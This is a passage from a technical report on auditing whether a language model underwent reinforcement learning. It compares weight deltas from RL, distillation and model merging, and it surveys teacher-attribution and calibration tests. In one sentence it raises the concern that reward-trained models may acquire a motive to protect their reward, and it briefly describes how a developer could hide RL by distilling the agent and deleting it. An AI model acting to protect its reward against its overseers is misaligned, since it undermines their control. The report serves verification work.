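| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Distillation from a 7B model | 0.14% | 66.8% | 12.3 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Distillation from an RL-trained 4B model | 0.04% | 79.0% | 20.3 | 4.5% |
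| Qwen3-4B | Distillation from itself, with a solution in view | 0.17% | 63.7% | 8.5 | 5.7% |
| MiniCPM5-1B-SFT | Distillation from specialised models | 0.07% | 81.7% | 12.3 | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distillation on household tasks (TCOD-B2F) | 0.06% | 81.4% | 13.5 | 5.3% |

The share of unchanged weights does not distinguish reinforcement learning from distillation. The student distilled from DeepScaleR kept 83.04% of its weights unchanged, compared with 77.89% for DeepScaleR itself, but the order was reversed for Qwen2.5-VL, which handles images as well as text. Spectral drift was below 0.004% in all seven distilled models, about as low as in DeepScaleR. A student's delta can also differ from its teacher's. JustRL changed about two thirds of its weights, while its student changed less than a third.

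TCOD-B2F is the most important case for an examiner looking for agentic RL, because its delta is about as small and sparse as DeepScaleR's. From the weights alone, the examiner would suspect that it was an agent trained with RL, although it learned from a teacher.

RL and on-policy distillation also tend to change the same weights. The weights changed in DeepScaleR and in its student overlapped three times as much as expected by chance. For Qwen2.5-VL, distillation changed 75.0% of the weights that RL had changed, 2.3 times the 33.2% expected by chance. Two distillation runs with different teachers overlapped at 2.6 times chance, and two with different data at 2.4 times. Because these overlaps are similar to those between RL and distillation, the positions of the changed weights don't help identify which method was used.

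Those positions are partly interchangeable. Yu and colleagues repeated the distillation of R1-Qwen but trained only the weights that the full run had changed. Accuracy on competition problems peaked at 35.1%, compared with 35.5% for full training and 32.9% when they trained a random set of weights of the same size. Distillation also worked when they trained only the weights that RL had changed, though generally not quite as well.

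Stable rank is the one measure in the table that might help. In all three cases where Yu and colleagues had an RL model and a distilled model from the same starting checkpoint, the distilled model had the lower stable rank. But Qwen3-1.7B-Base had a higher stable rank after distillation than any of the RL models, so the comparison can work only between models with the same starting checkpoint. Three cases with one run each are also too few to base a test on.

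### Why the deltas look alike

Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation both train the model on its own text, usually at a low learning rate. The low learning rate alone can account for much of the sparsity in the weight changes.

The two methods can also have nearly the same gradient. On-policy distillation often minimises the reverse KL between the student's probabilities s(v) and the teacher's t(v). For a fixed preceding text, its gradient is

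Σ s(v) · log( s(v) / t(v) ) · ∇ log s(v).

Differentiating the logarithm also produces the term Σ s(v) ∇ log s(v), but this is zero because it is the gradient of Σ s(v), which always equals 1. The remaining terms have the form of an RL update in which each token's advantage is log( t(v) / s(v) ). Suppose the student is about to write a digit and gives "3" and "4" a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 5% and 95%. The advantage is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3, if the student writes "3", and +0.64 if it writes "4". RLVR typically gives every token in the answer the same advantage.

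When RL has trained the teacher from the student's own starting checkpoint, even the objectives can coincide. Let p₀ be that checkpoint, r(y) the reward for an answer y, and β the strength of a penalty for drifting away from p₀. A teacher that has reached the optimum gives each answer the probability

t(y) = p₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reverse KL over whole answers then becomes

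KL(s ‖ t) = KL(s ‖ p₀) − (average reward of s) / β + log Z.

Minimising this is the same as maximising the average reward minus β times the drift, which is the objective the teacher was trained on. The distilled student would therefore be optimising the teacher's reward, even though no program ever computes it. Real teachers don't reach the optimum, and many developers drop the drift penalty, so the match is only approximate.

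The algebra cannot be the whole explanation. For Qwen2.5-VL, Yu and colleagues used forward KL over the 32 most likely tokens, which does not have this gradient, yet the model's delta still looked like those of the other distilled models. The low learning rate and the student-written text probably matter more.

### Looking for a teacher

If the examiner cannot distinguish the methods using the delta, they can look for signs of a teacher. Most available tests are designed for students trained on text the teacher wrote.

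Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how much training raised the probability of each candidate teacher's text. For a text y by a candidate, the score is

[ log p(y) under the examined model − log p(y) under the reference checkpoint ] / (number of tokens in y).

The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher. The subtraction matters because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. Using the examined model's probabilities alone, the method picked the wrong teacher for most of the test students. With the reference subtracted, it picked the right one after only 32 training examples. But the method needs the teacher's full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues scored only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, it never identified R1 as the teacher.

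Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, need only text, which suits an examiner who has no reference checkpoint. Their method, SCOUT, works as follows:

1. It replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five tags, such as determiner, noun, verb.
2. It averages the counts for each candidate teacher and drops the patterns that all candidates use about equally.
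3. It measures how close the examined model's answers are to each candidate's average, compared with how close the other candidates are.
4. It names the closest candidate, or none if the lead over the runner-up is too small.

The approach builds on *Who Taught You That?* (2025), which found that grammatical patterns identify teachers well above chance but far from perfectly.

To see whether the traces last, Jang and colleagues tested 12 public models that other developers had trained further from DeepSeek's distilled models. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, on both mathematics and conversation prompts. For ten of them, the further training used rewards or self-play and no new text from R1. So RL does not erase a teacher's style, and finding that style is not evidence that a model was trained without RL. However, all 12 models had the same teacher, and the only negative controls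 in that part of the study were two base models.

Changing the reference checkpoint could help show when a model was distilled. On mathematics prompts, Jang and colleagues also ran the method of Rawat and colleagues on these 12 models. It identified R1 as the teacher for all 12 when the reference was the base model, but for only three when the reference was the distilled parent. They present this as a weakness, since an auditor may not have the base model, but it might help an examiner check a developer's account. For example, if a developer says that a mathematics model was made from R1-Qwen by SFT on a named teacher's answers, that teacher's text should be more probable under the model than under R1-Qwen, relative to other candidates' text. A clear match would support the developer's account. Without one, the examiner would have a reason to ask for the training data.

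Another approach tests whether a particular question was in the distillation data. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) noticed that distilled models produce more near-certain tokens when answering questions they were trained on. Their score is the average of (1 − p)^0.6 over those of the first 300 answer tokens whose probability p is below 1. A low score suggests that the question was in the distillation data. For example, four tokens with probabilities of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.5 give (0.25 + 0.66)/2, or about 0.46. The method worked less well on a model trained with a learning rate of one millionth, which is the rate Yu and colleagues used for on-policy distillation.

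RL also makes tokens nearly certain, so a low score can't be used to tell which method made the question familiar. Zhang and colleagues found that Self-Critique, a test designed for RL data, did no better than chance on distilled models, with an AUC of 0.40 to 0.50. A positive Self-Critique result would therefore suggest RL in principle, but the test has also performed at chance on several RL models.

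A teacher model's owner can test for distillation in ways that an outside examiner can't. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, starts from the owner's query logs. It trains some models on the teacher's reasoning and others on independent solutions to the same problems, then compares the probabilities they assign to the teacher's text. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) slightly shifts the teacher's token probabilities to mark its outputs, so the owner can later test whether a student model has picked up the mark. This works only if the outputs were already marked when the student's developer collected them.

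| Test | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities, an earlier checkpoint, and the candidates' reasoning text | Named the right teacher for 19 of 19 test students and 7 of 7 public models; confirmed distillation in 13 of 19 and 6 of 7 |
| Jang and colleagues | Text from the examined model and the candidates | Named the right teacher for 12 of 12 public models; confirmed distillation in 18 of 19 test students for mathematics and 15 of 19 for conversation |
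| Zhang and colleagues | The suspected questions and the probabilities of the model's answer tokens | AUC of 0.56 to 0.92 |
| *Poster* | The teacher's logged reasoning and many models trained for comparison | Complete separation of distilled and independent models |

It is easier to identify a model's teacher than to confirm that it had one. Rawat and colleagues chose a decision threshold using their own student models, and it was right in only 15 of 28 tests on public models. Their result of 6 out of 7 comes from a threshold fitted to other students of R1, and an examiner may not have such students for every suspected teacher. Jang and colleagues found that SCOUT gave no false positives when they removed the true teacher from the candidates, but they warn that later SFT can hide an earlier teacher and that finding no teacher does not prove there was none.

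On-policy distillation is even harder to tell apart from RL, because the student never trains on the teacher's text. The test in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suits it better. It checks whether a candidate teacher gives unusually high probability to text that the suspected student wrote, which is close to what on-policy distillation optimises. But a model trained with RL from the same starting point as the candidate might well pass too. Jang and colleagues also found that adding closely related models to the pool of candidates sharply reduced SCOUT's ability to identify the exact teacher. This is a serious limitation, because developers who use on-policy distillation often take the teachers from the student's own family and may never release them.

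### Releases distilled from RL-trained experts

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes such a pipeline. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then GRPO. It then combined them into one student through on-policy distillation, which "entirely replaced" the mixed RL stage used to train its previous model across many fields. The student wrote answers, and training reduced a weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences between the student and more than ten experts. DeepSeek compared the full probability distributions at each token because estimates from the sampled token alone had made training unstable.

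Xiaomi's pipeline, in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), looks similar but differs in a way that matters here. Xiaomi also trained experts with RL, including agentic RL on tasks such as fixing software and searching the web. It then wrote the distillation itself as an RL objective and, by default, added a reward for the outcome:

advantage = log( t(v) / s(v) ) + α · A,

where A is an advantage of the kind GRPO computes and α sets its weight. With α above zero, the student receives RL updates in the narrow sense. Xiaomi also tested a version without the outcome reward, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with twelve specialist teachers in which the distillation loss is the entire objective. The word "distillation" in a model's documentation therefore does not settle whether there was a reward.

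Other developers place RL at different points in training. According to Yu and colleagues, GLM-5 uses on-policy distillation to restore abilities that can fade over successive training stages. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi ran mixed RL before distillation and trained some of the teachers by SFT because their tasks lacked reliable rewards. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) is a more awkward case because it creates the student by merging the weights of five RL-trained specialists, then distills the specialists into it. The student's weights therefore contain changes made by RL before distillation begins.

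Distillation from RL-trained teachers is becoming more common. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports four specialists trained with RL from one SFT checkpoint, and *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model distilled from four RL-trained teachers that is small enough to run on a phone.

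### What "underwent RL" should mean

In the narrow sense, which counts only RL updates to a model's own weights or those of its direct ancestors, MiMo-V2.6 underwent RL, and so did MiMo-V2-Flash if Xiaomi kept its default setting. DeepSeek-V4 apparently did not, assuming it didn't start from the weights of one of its expert teachers, but it depends on RL as heavily as the other two.

One reason to judge only the checkpoint and its direct ancestors is that a rule that also counted learning from an RL-trained model as RL would cover nearly every new model. Rawat and colleagues describe current model lineages as heavily entangled, and developers routinely train on text from other companies' models. The rule would apply even to a developer that had only collected web pages that a chatbot helped to write. A developer can also certify what it did to its own weights, but often cannot know how someone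 else trained a teacher model. Finally, a student model that never received a reward may not acquire the motive to protect its reward that worried Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, though this would need testing.

One reason to count RL on a model's teachers is that a narrower rule would be easy to avoid. A developer could train an agent with RL, distill it into a fresh copy of the base model, delete the agent and truthfully say that the released weights never received an RL update. DeepSeek uses nearly this pipeline, though the reasons it gives are about performance. Behaviour shaped by reward also survives distillation. DeepSeek-V4 offers three levels of reasoning effort, which DeepSeek created by applying different length penalties during the experts' RL. In Xiaomi's tests on mathematics and code, the student matched or beat its strongest teacher in most areas. A student that exactly reproduced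 its teacher's probabilities would behave the same way as the teacher, even if only the teacher had been trained with RL.

The argument for including teachers seems stronger for a rule about dangerous agents, as long as the rule covers only teachers that the developer deliberately used. That would include DeepSeek's experts and exclude stray chatbot text on the web. The narrow sense is clearer for a purely factual declaration about training, but the developer should have to name the teachers and say how they were trained. A limit on post-training computation, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would also need a rule on whether the experts' training counts.

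The wording also affects what an examiner can check. For DeepSeek-V4, a small, sparse change from the student's starting checkpoint would fit both the published account and an undisclosed RL stage. The examiner would need the experts' weights and the training logs to determine whether the student's updates ever used a reward.

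## Recognising skills added by merging models

A developer can give a model skills learned through RL without training it, by adding the weight changes from another model's RL run to the model's weights. Those weights then contain the results of RL training that the model itself never went through.

### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the term task vector for a weight delta that a developer adds to other models. Adding a task vector τ to a model with weights θ gives

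θ(new) = θ + λτ,

where λ sets the strength. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trying several values on held-out data. The table shows the arithmetic for four weights, with λ = 0.5. The sibling is another model made from the same base, here by SFT.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Base model after RL | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
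| Task vector | 0.02 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Sibling | 0.53 | −0.24 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Sibling plus half the task vector | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.105 | 0.32 |

A developer can also subtract a task vector to weaken a behaviour. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

The two models need the same architecture because the addition works position by position. They also need a common ancestor, because neurons at the same position in models trained from separate random starts have unrelated functions, and the change would alter the wrong ones. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, add that the vocabularies must match. They justify the method by linear mode connectivity, the finding that two models fine-tuned from the same start can usually be blended in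 any proportion without the result performing much worse than the weaker of the two. This finding supports blending those two models, but it doesn't guarantee that adding their difference to a third model will improve it.

### How much skill survives the transfer

Zbeeb and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models trained on the same school mathematics problems, one with SFT and one with GRPO, and added the difference between their weights to Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. In *Knowledge is Not Enough*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained a model with SFT and then RL on one set of documents. They added the RL delta to a model that had only had SFT on other documents, and repeated the experiment with software tools. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) added a text model's RL delta to a model that also reads images. In *Behavior Knowledge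 Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) combined three agents for coding, tool use and long documents, which other groups had trained with RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Experiment | Recipient before | Recipient after | RL-trained model | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zbeeb and colleagues, school mathematics | 45.1% | 47.7% | 46.8% | Over 100% |
| Tang and colleagues, questions on long documents | 32.9% | 44.6% | 46.2% | 88% |
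| Tang and colleagues, tool use | 21.9% | 32.2% | Not measured | Unknown |
| Ji and colleagues, mathematics with images | 75.0% | 76.1% | Cannot read images | Unknown |
| Yuan and colleagues, tool calls, ordinary merge | 61.5% | 78.5% | 90.0% | 60% |
| Yuan and colleagues, tool calls, their own method | 61.5% | 91.3% | 90.0% | 104% |

The 88% is the most informative share because it compares the transfer with 100 steps of RL on the recipient itself, but the comparison covered only ten documents. In the mathematics experiment, the RL-trained model was barely better than the recipient was before the transfer, so its share means little, and every score came from a single run. The tool-call rows average the two larger of four tests.

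The tool-use experiment matters most to an examiner concerned with agentic RL. Tang and colleagues took the delta from RL on film-related tools alone and added it to a model that had learned about the other tools only through SFT. This raised the success rate in all 20 of the other categories they tested.

Ji and colleagues added the delta at just 5% of its strength. They got a better score, 79.2%, by adding only the leading direction of each matrix, scaled up to the size of the full delta. These results are puzzling because, at 5% strength, a change survives rounding to bf16 only if it was larger than about ten bf16 steps in the donor, the model that supplies the delta. If the donor's weights changed as little as DeepScaleR's did, rounding should have erased nearly all of the edit. The gains need to be replicated, but if they hold, a transplant can improve a model while leaving almost every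 weight unchanged.

Keeping only the delta's leading direction also helped when the donor was trained with methods other than RL. In a version of the experiment that blended in some of the donor's starting weights, the leading direction alone beat the full delta by 4.3 points for RL, 2.6 for on-policy distillation, 1.2 for offline distillation and 0.9 for SFT. A transplanted rank-one delta therefore doesn't prove that the donor was trained with RL.

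A developer can also copy whole layers from another model. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, replaced 15 to 35% of the layers in six instruction-tuned models with the same layers from reasoning-trained siblings. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 points on one set of mathematics problems and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two harder sets. Only three of the six donors were trained with RL, and the others were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Layer copying is easy to detect if the donor is public, because the copied weights match it exactly. Behaviour is less reliable evidence, because most recipients' behaviour moved only part of the way towards that of their donors.

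### Why RL-trained models merge differently

The two tool-call results in the table differ because averaging shrinks sparse deltas. Training had changed 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, 46.2% of the tool agent's and 54.3% of the long-document agent's. If a weight changed in only one of the three agents, averaging leaves a third of that change. In bf16, a third of a one-step change rounds to zero. Yuan and colleagues' method averages only the weights that changed in at least two agents, and keeps the other changes in full.

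Wu and colleagues found that a merged model can score below or above the mean of its two parents. They merged every same-size pair from three RL models with 1.5 billion weights and three with 7 billion, using five existing methods. They also merged one pair of SFT models at each size, using four of those methods. Simply averaging the larger RL models lowered scores by 3 to 9 points on school mathematics and 12 to 18 on harder problems, compared with the mean of the two parents. The larger SFT pair gained 8 and 13 points, respectively.

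The 13-point gain from merging the SFT models overstates the benefit. One parent scored 45.5% on the harder problems and the other 71.5%, and the merged model's 71.9% was about what their common base had scored before any SFT. Merging the smaller SFT pair lost 4 points on the same test. The evidence that merging damages RL models is stronger, since all three merges of larger RL models scored 61 to 63%, well below the base model's 71.5%.

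The cause of the failure is less clear. Wu and colleagues attribute it to separate RL runs producing nearly perpendicular deltas. But Ilharco and colleagues also found nearly perpendicular task vectors, and suggested that this is why adding them works so well. Tang and colleagues make the same argument for adding RL deltas to SFT models, so perpendicular deltas can't be enough to explain the failure. Direct conflict between the changes doesn't seem to be enough either. When Wu and colleagues averaged DeepScaleR with a coding model, the two had moved only 1.9% of the weights in opposite directions, yet the merged model scored 15.2% on a coding test, down from the coding model's 36.6%.

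In a comparison of activations, the averaged SFT model fell on a broad ridge of common activation patterns, while the averaged RL model fell outside the narrow region its parent models occupied. The comparison covered only one pair of SFT models and one pair of RL models, with activations reduced to two dimensions.

Perpendicular deltas help an examiner, whatever their cause. If separate RL runs from the same checkpoint rarely move the weights in the same direction, a clear match with a known RL delta is unlikely to be a coincidence.

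### Testing for a donor's delta

A merged model's delta is the sum of its own training and a scaled copy of the donor's delta. To look for the copy, the examiner can do the following:

1. Subtract the closest published ancestor from the suspect model. Call the result D, the unexplained delta.
2. For each known RL model in the same family, subtract the checkpoint from just before its RL stage. Call the result R.
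3. Compute the cosine between D and R, and estimate the strength of the copy as λ = (D·R) / (R·R), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up.
4. Repeat this with RL models trained after the suspect's release. The suspect cannot contain their deltas, so their cosines show what occurs by chance.

Suppose the examiner has the merged model from the four-weight example and the base, but the developer never published the sibling. Then D is (0.04, −0.04, 0.005, 0.02) and R is the task vector (0.02, 0, −0.03, 0). The products of their matching entries add up to 0.00065 and R·R is 0.0013, so the estimated strength is 0.5. The cosine is 0.30. The estimate equals the true strength only because the sibling's SFT delta in this example is perpendicular to the task vector.

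A cosine of 0.30 could easily be chance with four weights, but two independent random vectors of 1.5 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003. Real deltas have more structure than random vectors, so their cosines will be larger by chance, which is why the fourth step is needed.

A model that contains a copied RL delta can still have a small cosine with that delta. If a developer gave R1-Qwen light SFT with a delta of 0.8% and then added DeepScaleR's RL delta of 0.07% at full strength, the cosine would be only about 0.09 if the two deltas were perpendicular. The estimated strength would still be close to 1. The test would be much easier if the developer published the SFT checkpoint, because subtracting it would leave almost nothing but the RL delta.

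The second step has to use a checkpoint that keeps the donor's SFT out of R. Otherwise, a match might show only that both models had similar SFT. Tang and colleagues found that two separate SFT deltas were markedly correlated, while SFT and RL deltas were nearly perpendicular.

An estimated strength near 1 could also mean that the developer made the suspect by training the donor further. Either way, the suspect's weights include RL updates, and the donor counts as an ancestor that itself underwent RL. A developer who says "we never ran RL on this model" may be telling the truth about the recipient while leaving out the merge.

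### Recovering the recipe of a merge

If several public models might be parents, the examiner can estimate all their shares of the merge at once. The modelDNA tool does this from the same sampled weights it uses to test lineage. Most merging methods produce weights close to a weighted sum of the parents' weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir look for the shares that best reproduce the suspect's weights.

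Ordinary regression fails here because the parents are nearly identical, with cosines of 0.99 or more. The tool therefore requires the shares to add up to 1. If y is the suspect's sample, x₀ the common base's and xᵢ the other candidates', this turns the problem into

y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ (xᵢ − x₀),

where βᵢ is the share of candidate i. The regression now uses task vectors, which are usually far enough apart to separate.

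Bin Adil and Aamir checked the results against merges with published recipes. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose two parents contribute different amounts in different layers, the recovered shares correlated with the published ones at 0.999 in the attention layers and 0.970 in the feed-forward layers. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, the tool estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

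Even so, the tool labelled Monarch-7B ambiguous. It reports a merge only if a mixture of parents removes at least 30% of the difference left by the best single parent. It needs this threshold because adding an irrelevant second parent to an ordinary fine-tune removes about 25% by chance. Monarch-7B reached only 22%, partly because its merge recipe randomly dropped some of the parents' changes.

This threshold could easily miss an RL donor. In the R1-Qwen example, if the SFT checkpoint is unpublished, adding DeepScaleR to the mixture would remove less than 1% of the remaining difference. The correlation test is more sensitive because it checks for one particular delta, however little of the total difference that delta explains.

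Both methods fail if the donor is unpublished. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and the tool gave Monarch-7B a share of 1.000 when that model was among the candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir replaced Monarch-7B with its own parents, the tool gave one parent a share of 0.44. The tool did not report a merge, but someone reading only the shares would have wrongly concluded that this parent was merged directly into AlphaMonarch-7B. If a developer trains a private RL model and merges it into a public one, the private model can't be included among the candidates, so a negative result can't rule out a merge.

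### When the developer averages checkpoints

Developers also routinely average several late checkpoints of one run to smooth out noise. These checkpoints share the same training history, but their average can differ from every one of them in sparsity and rank.

The effect of averaging on sparsity depends on the number format. Near 0.02, for example, bf16 values are 0.00012 apart. If a weight of that size is one step higher in one of four checkpoints, the average moves by 0.00003, which rounds back to the original value. If it is one step higher in three of the four, the average moves by 0.00009, which rounds up to a full step. Averaging in bf16 therefore removes changes that appear in only a few checkpoints, and the result may have more unchanged weights than the last checkpoint.

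A 32-bit average of checkpoints preserves small weight changes, including those that training later reversed. In the PRIME run described earlier, 20% of the weights had changed by the end, and another 8% changed but returned to their original values. If the averaged checkpoints included all of these changes, the 32-bit average could show 28% of the weights as changed. Rounding both files to bf16 before counting removes most of this difference.

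Averaging checkpoints tends to lower the stable rank because it preserves the changes they all share and shrinks the rest. Suppose each of four deltas has one shared direction with a singular value of 10 and a hundred directions of its own with singular values of 1. Each delta has a stable rank of 2. In the average, the shared direction keeps its singular value of 10 and those of the other 400 directions fall to 0.25, so the stable rank drops to 1.25. Real checkpoints from late in a run probably differ from each other much less than these do. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for image models settled quickly into their final direction during training.

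Averaging separate runs can raise the stable rank. If two deltas with a stable rank of 2 share no directions, averaging them halves every singular value but doubles the number of them, so the stable rank rises to 4. Averaging can also make LoRA harder to recognise. The average of two checkpoints from a run with rank-32 adapters can have rank 64, so the sharp drop in the singular values may come later than the adapter's rank would suggest.

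Averaging checkpoints can make an SFT delta sparser and more concentrated, so the examiner should ask whether the released weights are an average and, if so, which checkpoints were averaged. If the separate checkpoints are available, the examiner can avoid this problem by measuring each one individually.

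## Calibrating the tests on models whose training is published

A measurement such as "77% of the weights are unchanged" is evidence only if the examiner knows how often it occurs in RL models and in other models. The earlier dividing line of 65%, for example, failed on the student models that Piskorz and colleagues trained at a low learning rate, which had not been used to set it. An examiner should therefore try each test on models whose training is known before using it on a disputed one.

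Work on related problems shows that an untried threshold can produce many false positives. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for planted trigger phrases by comparing a suspect's weight delta with those of clean fine-tunes. The test wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained at a different learning rate from the comparison models. After Khilar rescaled all the deltas to the same typical length, it flagged none of the six and still caught every planted trigger. *SciCheck* (2026) tests whether a training run was honest. At fixed settings, one standard outlier detector rejected 13%, 24% or 34% of honest runs, depending on the type of network.

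### Public models with known histories

The most complete records come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. For *Tulu 3* (2024), it trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published a checkpoint after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes models that Ai2 pretrained itself, and for these it also published the pretraining data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

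*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three lines of models. Think models reason at length before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from the base to RLVR. The RL-Zero models are especially useful because their delta from the base comes only from RL. They come in separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following, general tasks and a mixture, and Ai2's *olmo 3 post training* collection includes intermediate checkpoints for each domain. However, the base's mid-training data already included instructions and reasoning traces, and Ai2 merged two mid-training runs to make the 32-billion-weight version.

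The models in *EvoLM* (2025) are small, and each is named after its training recipe. For example, 1B-160BT-8+42BT-100Kep1-400Kep8 has 1 billion weights and was trained on 160 billion tokens of pretraining, another 50 billion of continued pretraining, one pass over 100,000 SFT examples and eight passes over 400,000 RL examples. SimpleRL-Zoo, which supplied the RL checkpoints for Tsatsos's preliminary run, applied GRPO to ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. It covers the widest range of base models but has no matching SFT runs.

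Some newer releases add useful pairs. pre-to-post-olmo's *Math-Models* starts from 15 pretraining checkpoints of a small OLMo 2 model and includes, for each, the checkpoints after a final pretraining phase, after SFT and after RL. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* continues the RLVR of an Ai2 model for 1,850 steps with the same recipe, which shows what more RL does to a model already trained with it. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) comes with LoRA adapters trained from one base model by several methods.

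The table gives sizes in billions of weights and learning rates in millionths.

| Models | Sizes | Published stages | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 8, 70, 405 | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | Code and data public; SFT at 5 (8B) and 2 (70B), DPO at 0.5 |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | Code, data and logs public; SFT at 4 (32B), RLVR at 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | 7, 32 | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | Code, data and logs public |
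| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | 7 | Base, then RLVR at several steps | Code, data and logs public |
| EvoLM | 1, 4 | Includes checkpoints from during PPO | Amounts of training in the model names |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.5–32 | RL models from ten public bases | GRPO on mathematics |
| Math-Models | 1 | Pretraining, final phase, SFT, RL | Same stages from 15 starting points |
| Olmo 3.1 7B Think | 7 | RLVR, then more RLVR | Same recipe, 1,850 more steps |
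| Nikolich and colleagues | 4 | LoRA adapters for SFT, DPO, GRPO and others | Settings in the paper; SFT at 0.5 to 50 |

*Coopshift* (2026) lists further families with separate SFT and RL checkpoints, including DeepSeekMath, InternLM2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade.

The examiner can work out a release's precision from its file size and number of weights. Ai2's *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code* is 14.6 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of about 7 billion weights, so it is in a 16-bit format. The same weights in 32 bits would take about 29 gigabytes. The examiner should check every checkpoint this way, because a developer can publish one stage in 32 bits and the next in 16.

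A checkpoint's obvious parent is sometimes the wrong one. *Coopshift* notes that InternLM2's SFT model started from a checkpoint called InternLM2-Base, and that the parent listed for SmolLM2's SFT model is not the published base. Olmo 3's Instruct SFT model may be another case. Ai2's *OLMo 3 7B Think* card lists it directly below the base, but an unofficial summary of *Olmo 3* says Ai2 started it from the Think SFT model. If so, a delta measured from the base would contain two rounds of SFT.

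### Building the calibration set

1. Make one row for each adjacent pair, meaning two checkpoints with a single training stage between them. Tulu 3 8B gives three rows: base to SFT, SFT to DPO, and DPO to RLVR. A row from the base to the final model would mix all three stages.
2. Confirm the parent. The metadata of Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think DPO*, for example, names the SFT checkpoint it started from. If the records conflict, compare the sizes of the deltas from each candidate.
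3. Pin both checkpoints to a revision, the code that identifies one exact version of the files. The repository for the RL-Zero code model has had 14 changes, including one to its configuration file. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) gives the revisions it used for every stage of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tulu 3.
4. Record the method, who wrote the training text, the optimiser, the peak learning rate and its schedule, the number of steps, the batch size, the weight decay and the random seed. Also record whether the developer used LoRA, a 32-bit master copy or averaging. If something is unpublished, write "unknown" instead of guessing.
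5. Compute every measure with the same program and the same rules for rounding and equality.
6. Set aside whole model families for testing. Use only the remaining families to choose measures and thresholds.
7. Write the thresholds down, then score the held-out families once.

The learning rate matters most in the fourth step, because public recipes use such different rates for SFT and RL that the rate alone nearly identifies the method. *WildTrace* (2026) trained Olmo 3 models with a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for GRPO. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used 4 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for RL. A test calibrated on such pairs could appear to detect RL when it only detects small weight updates. The examiner can check for this by building a second test that uses only the size of the delta. If the full test is no more accurate than the second, it probably detects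 little that is specific to RL.

The step count would also be misleading if the learning rate were near zero for half the run. When *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated the mid-training of a small OLMo 2 model, the learning rate was zero for only the last 11 of 23,852 updates, too few to matter much.

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) is a good example of the sixth step, although it detects the effects of models training on their own output rather than reinforcement learning. It withholds every row from one of three model families, then uses only the other two to choose two measures and compute the averages for scaling them. It repeats this for each family, and the average AUC is 0.935. Choosing the measures on all three families first would have leaked information about the test family into the test.

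To set the threshold, the examiner needs enough models trained without RL. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which tests whether a provider used private documents in RL, trained 50 models in compliance with the rules and 50 in violation of them. It set the threshold at the score that 90% of the compliant models stayed below, and 60 to 67% of the noncompliant models exceeded it. With only ten compliant models, one unusual model could have shifted the threshold a lot.

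### How many independent cases there are

Ai2 alone has published about 20 pairs of checkpoints in which the second adds RLVR to the first. Including the SFT and DPO pairs from the same models could bring a calibration set to 40 rows, but these would be far from 40 independent cases because they come from only three model families (Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3).

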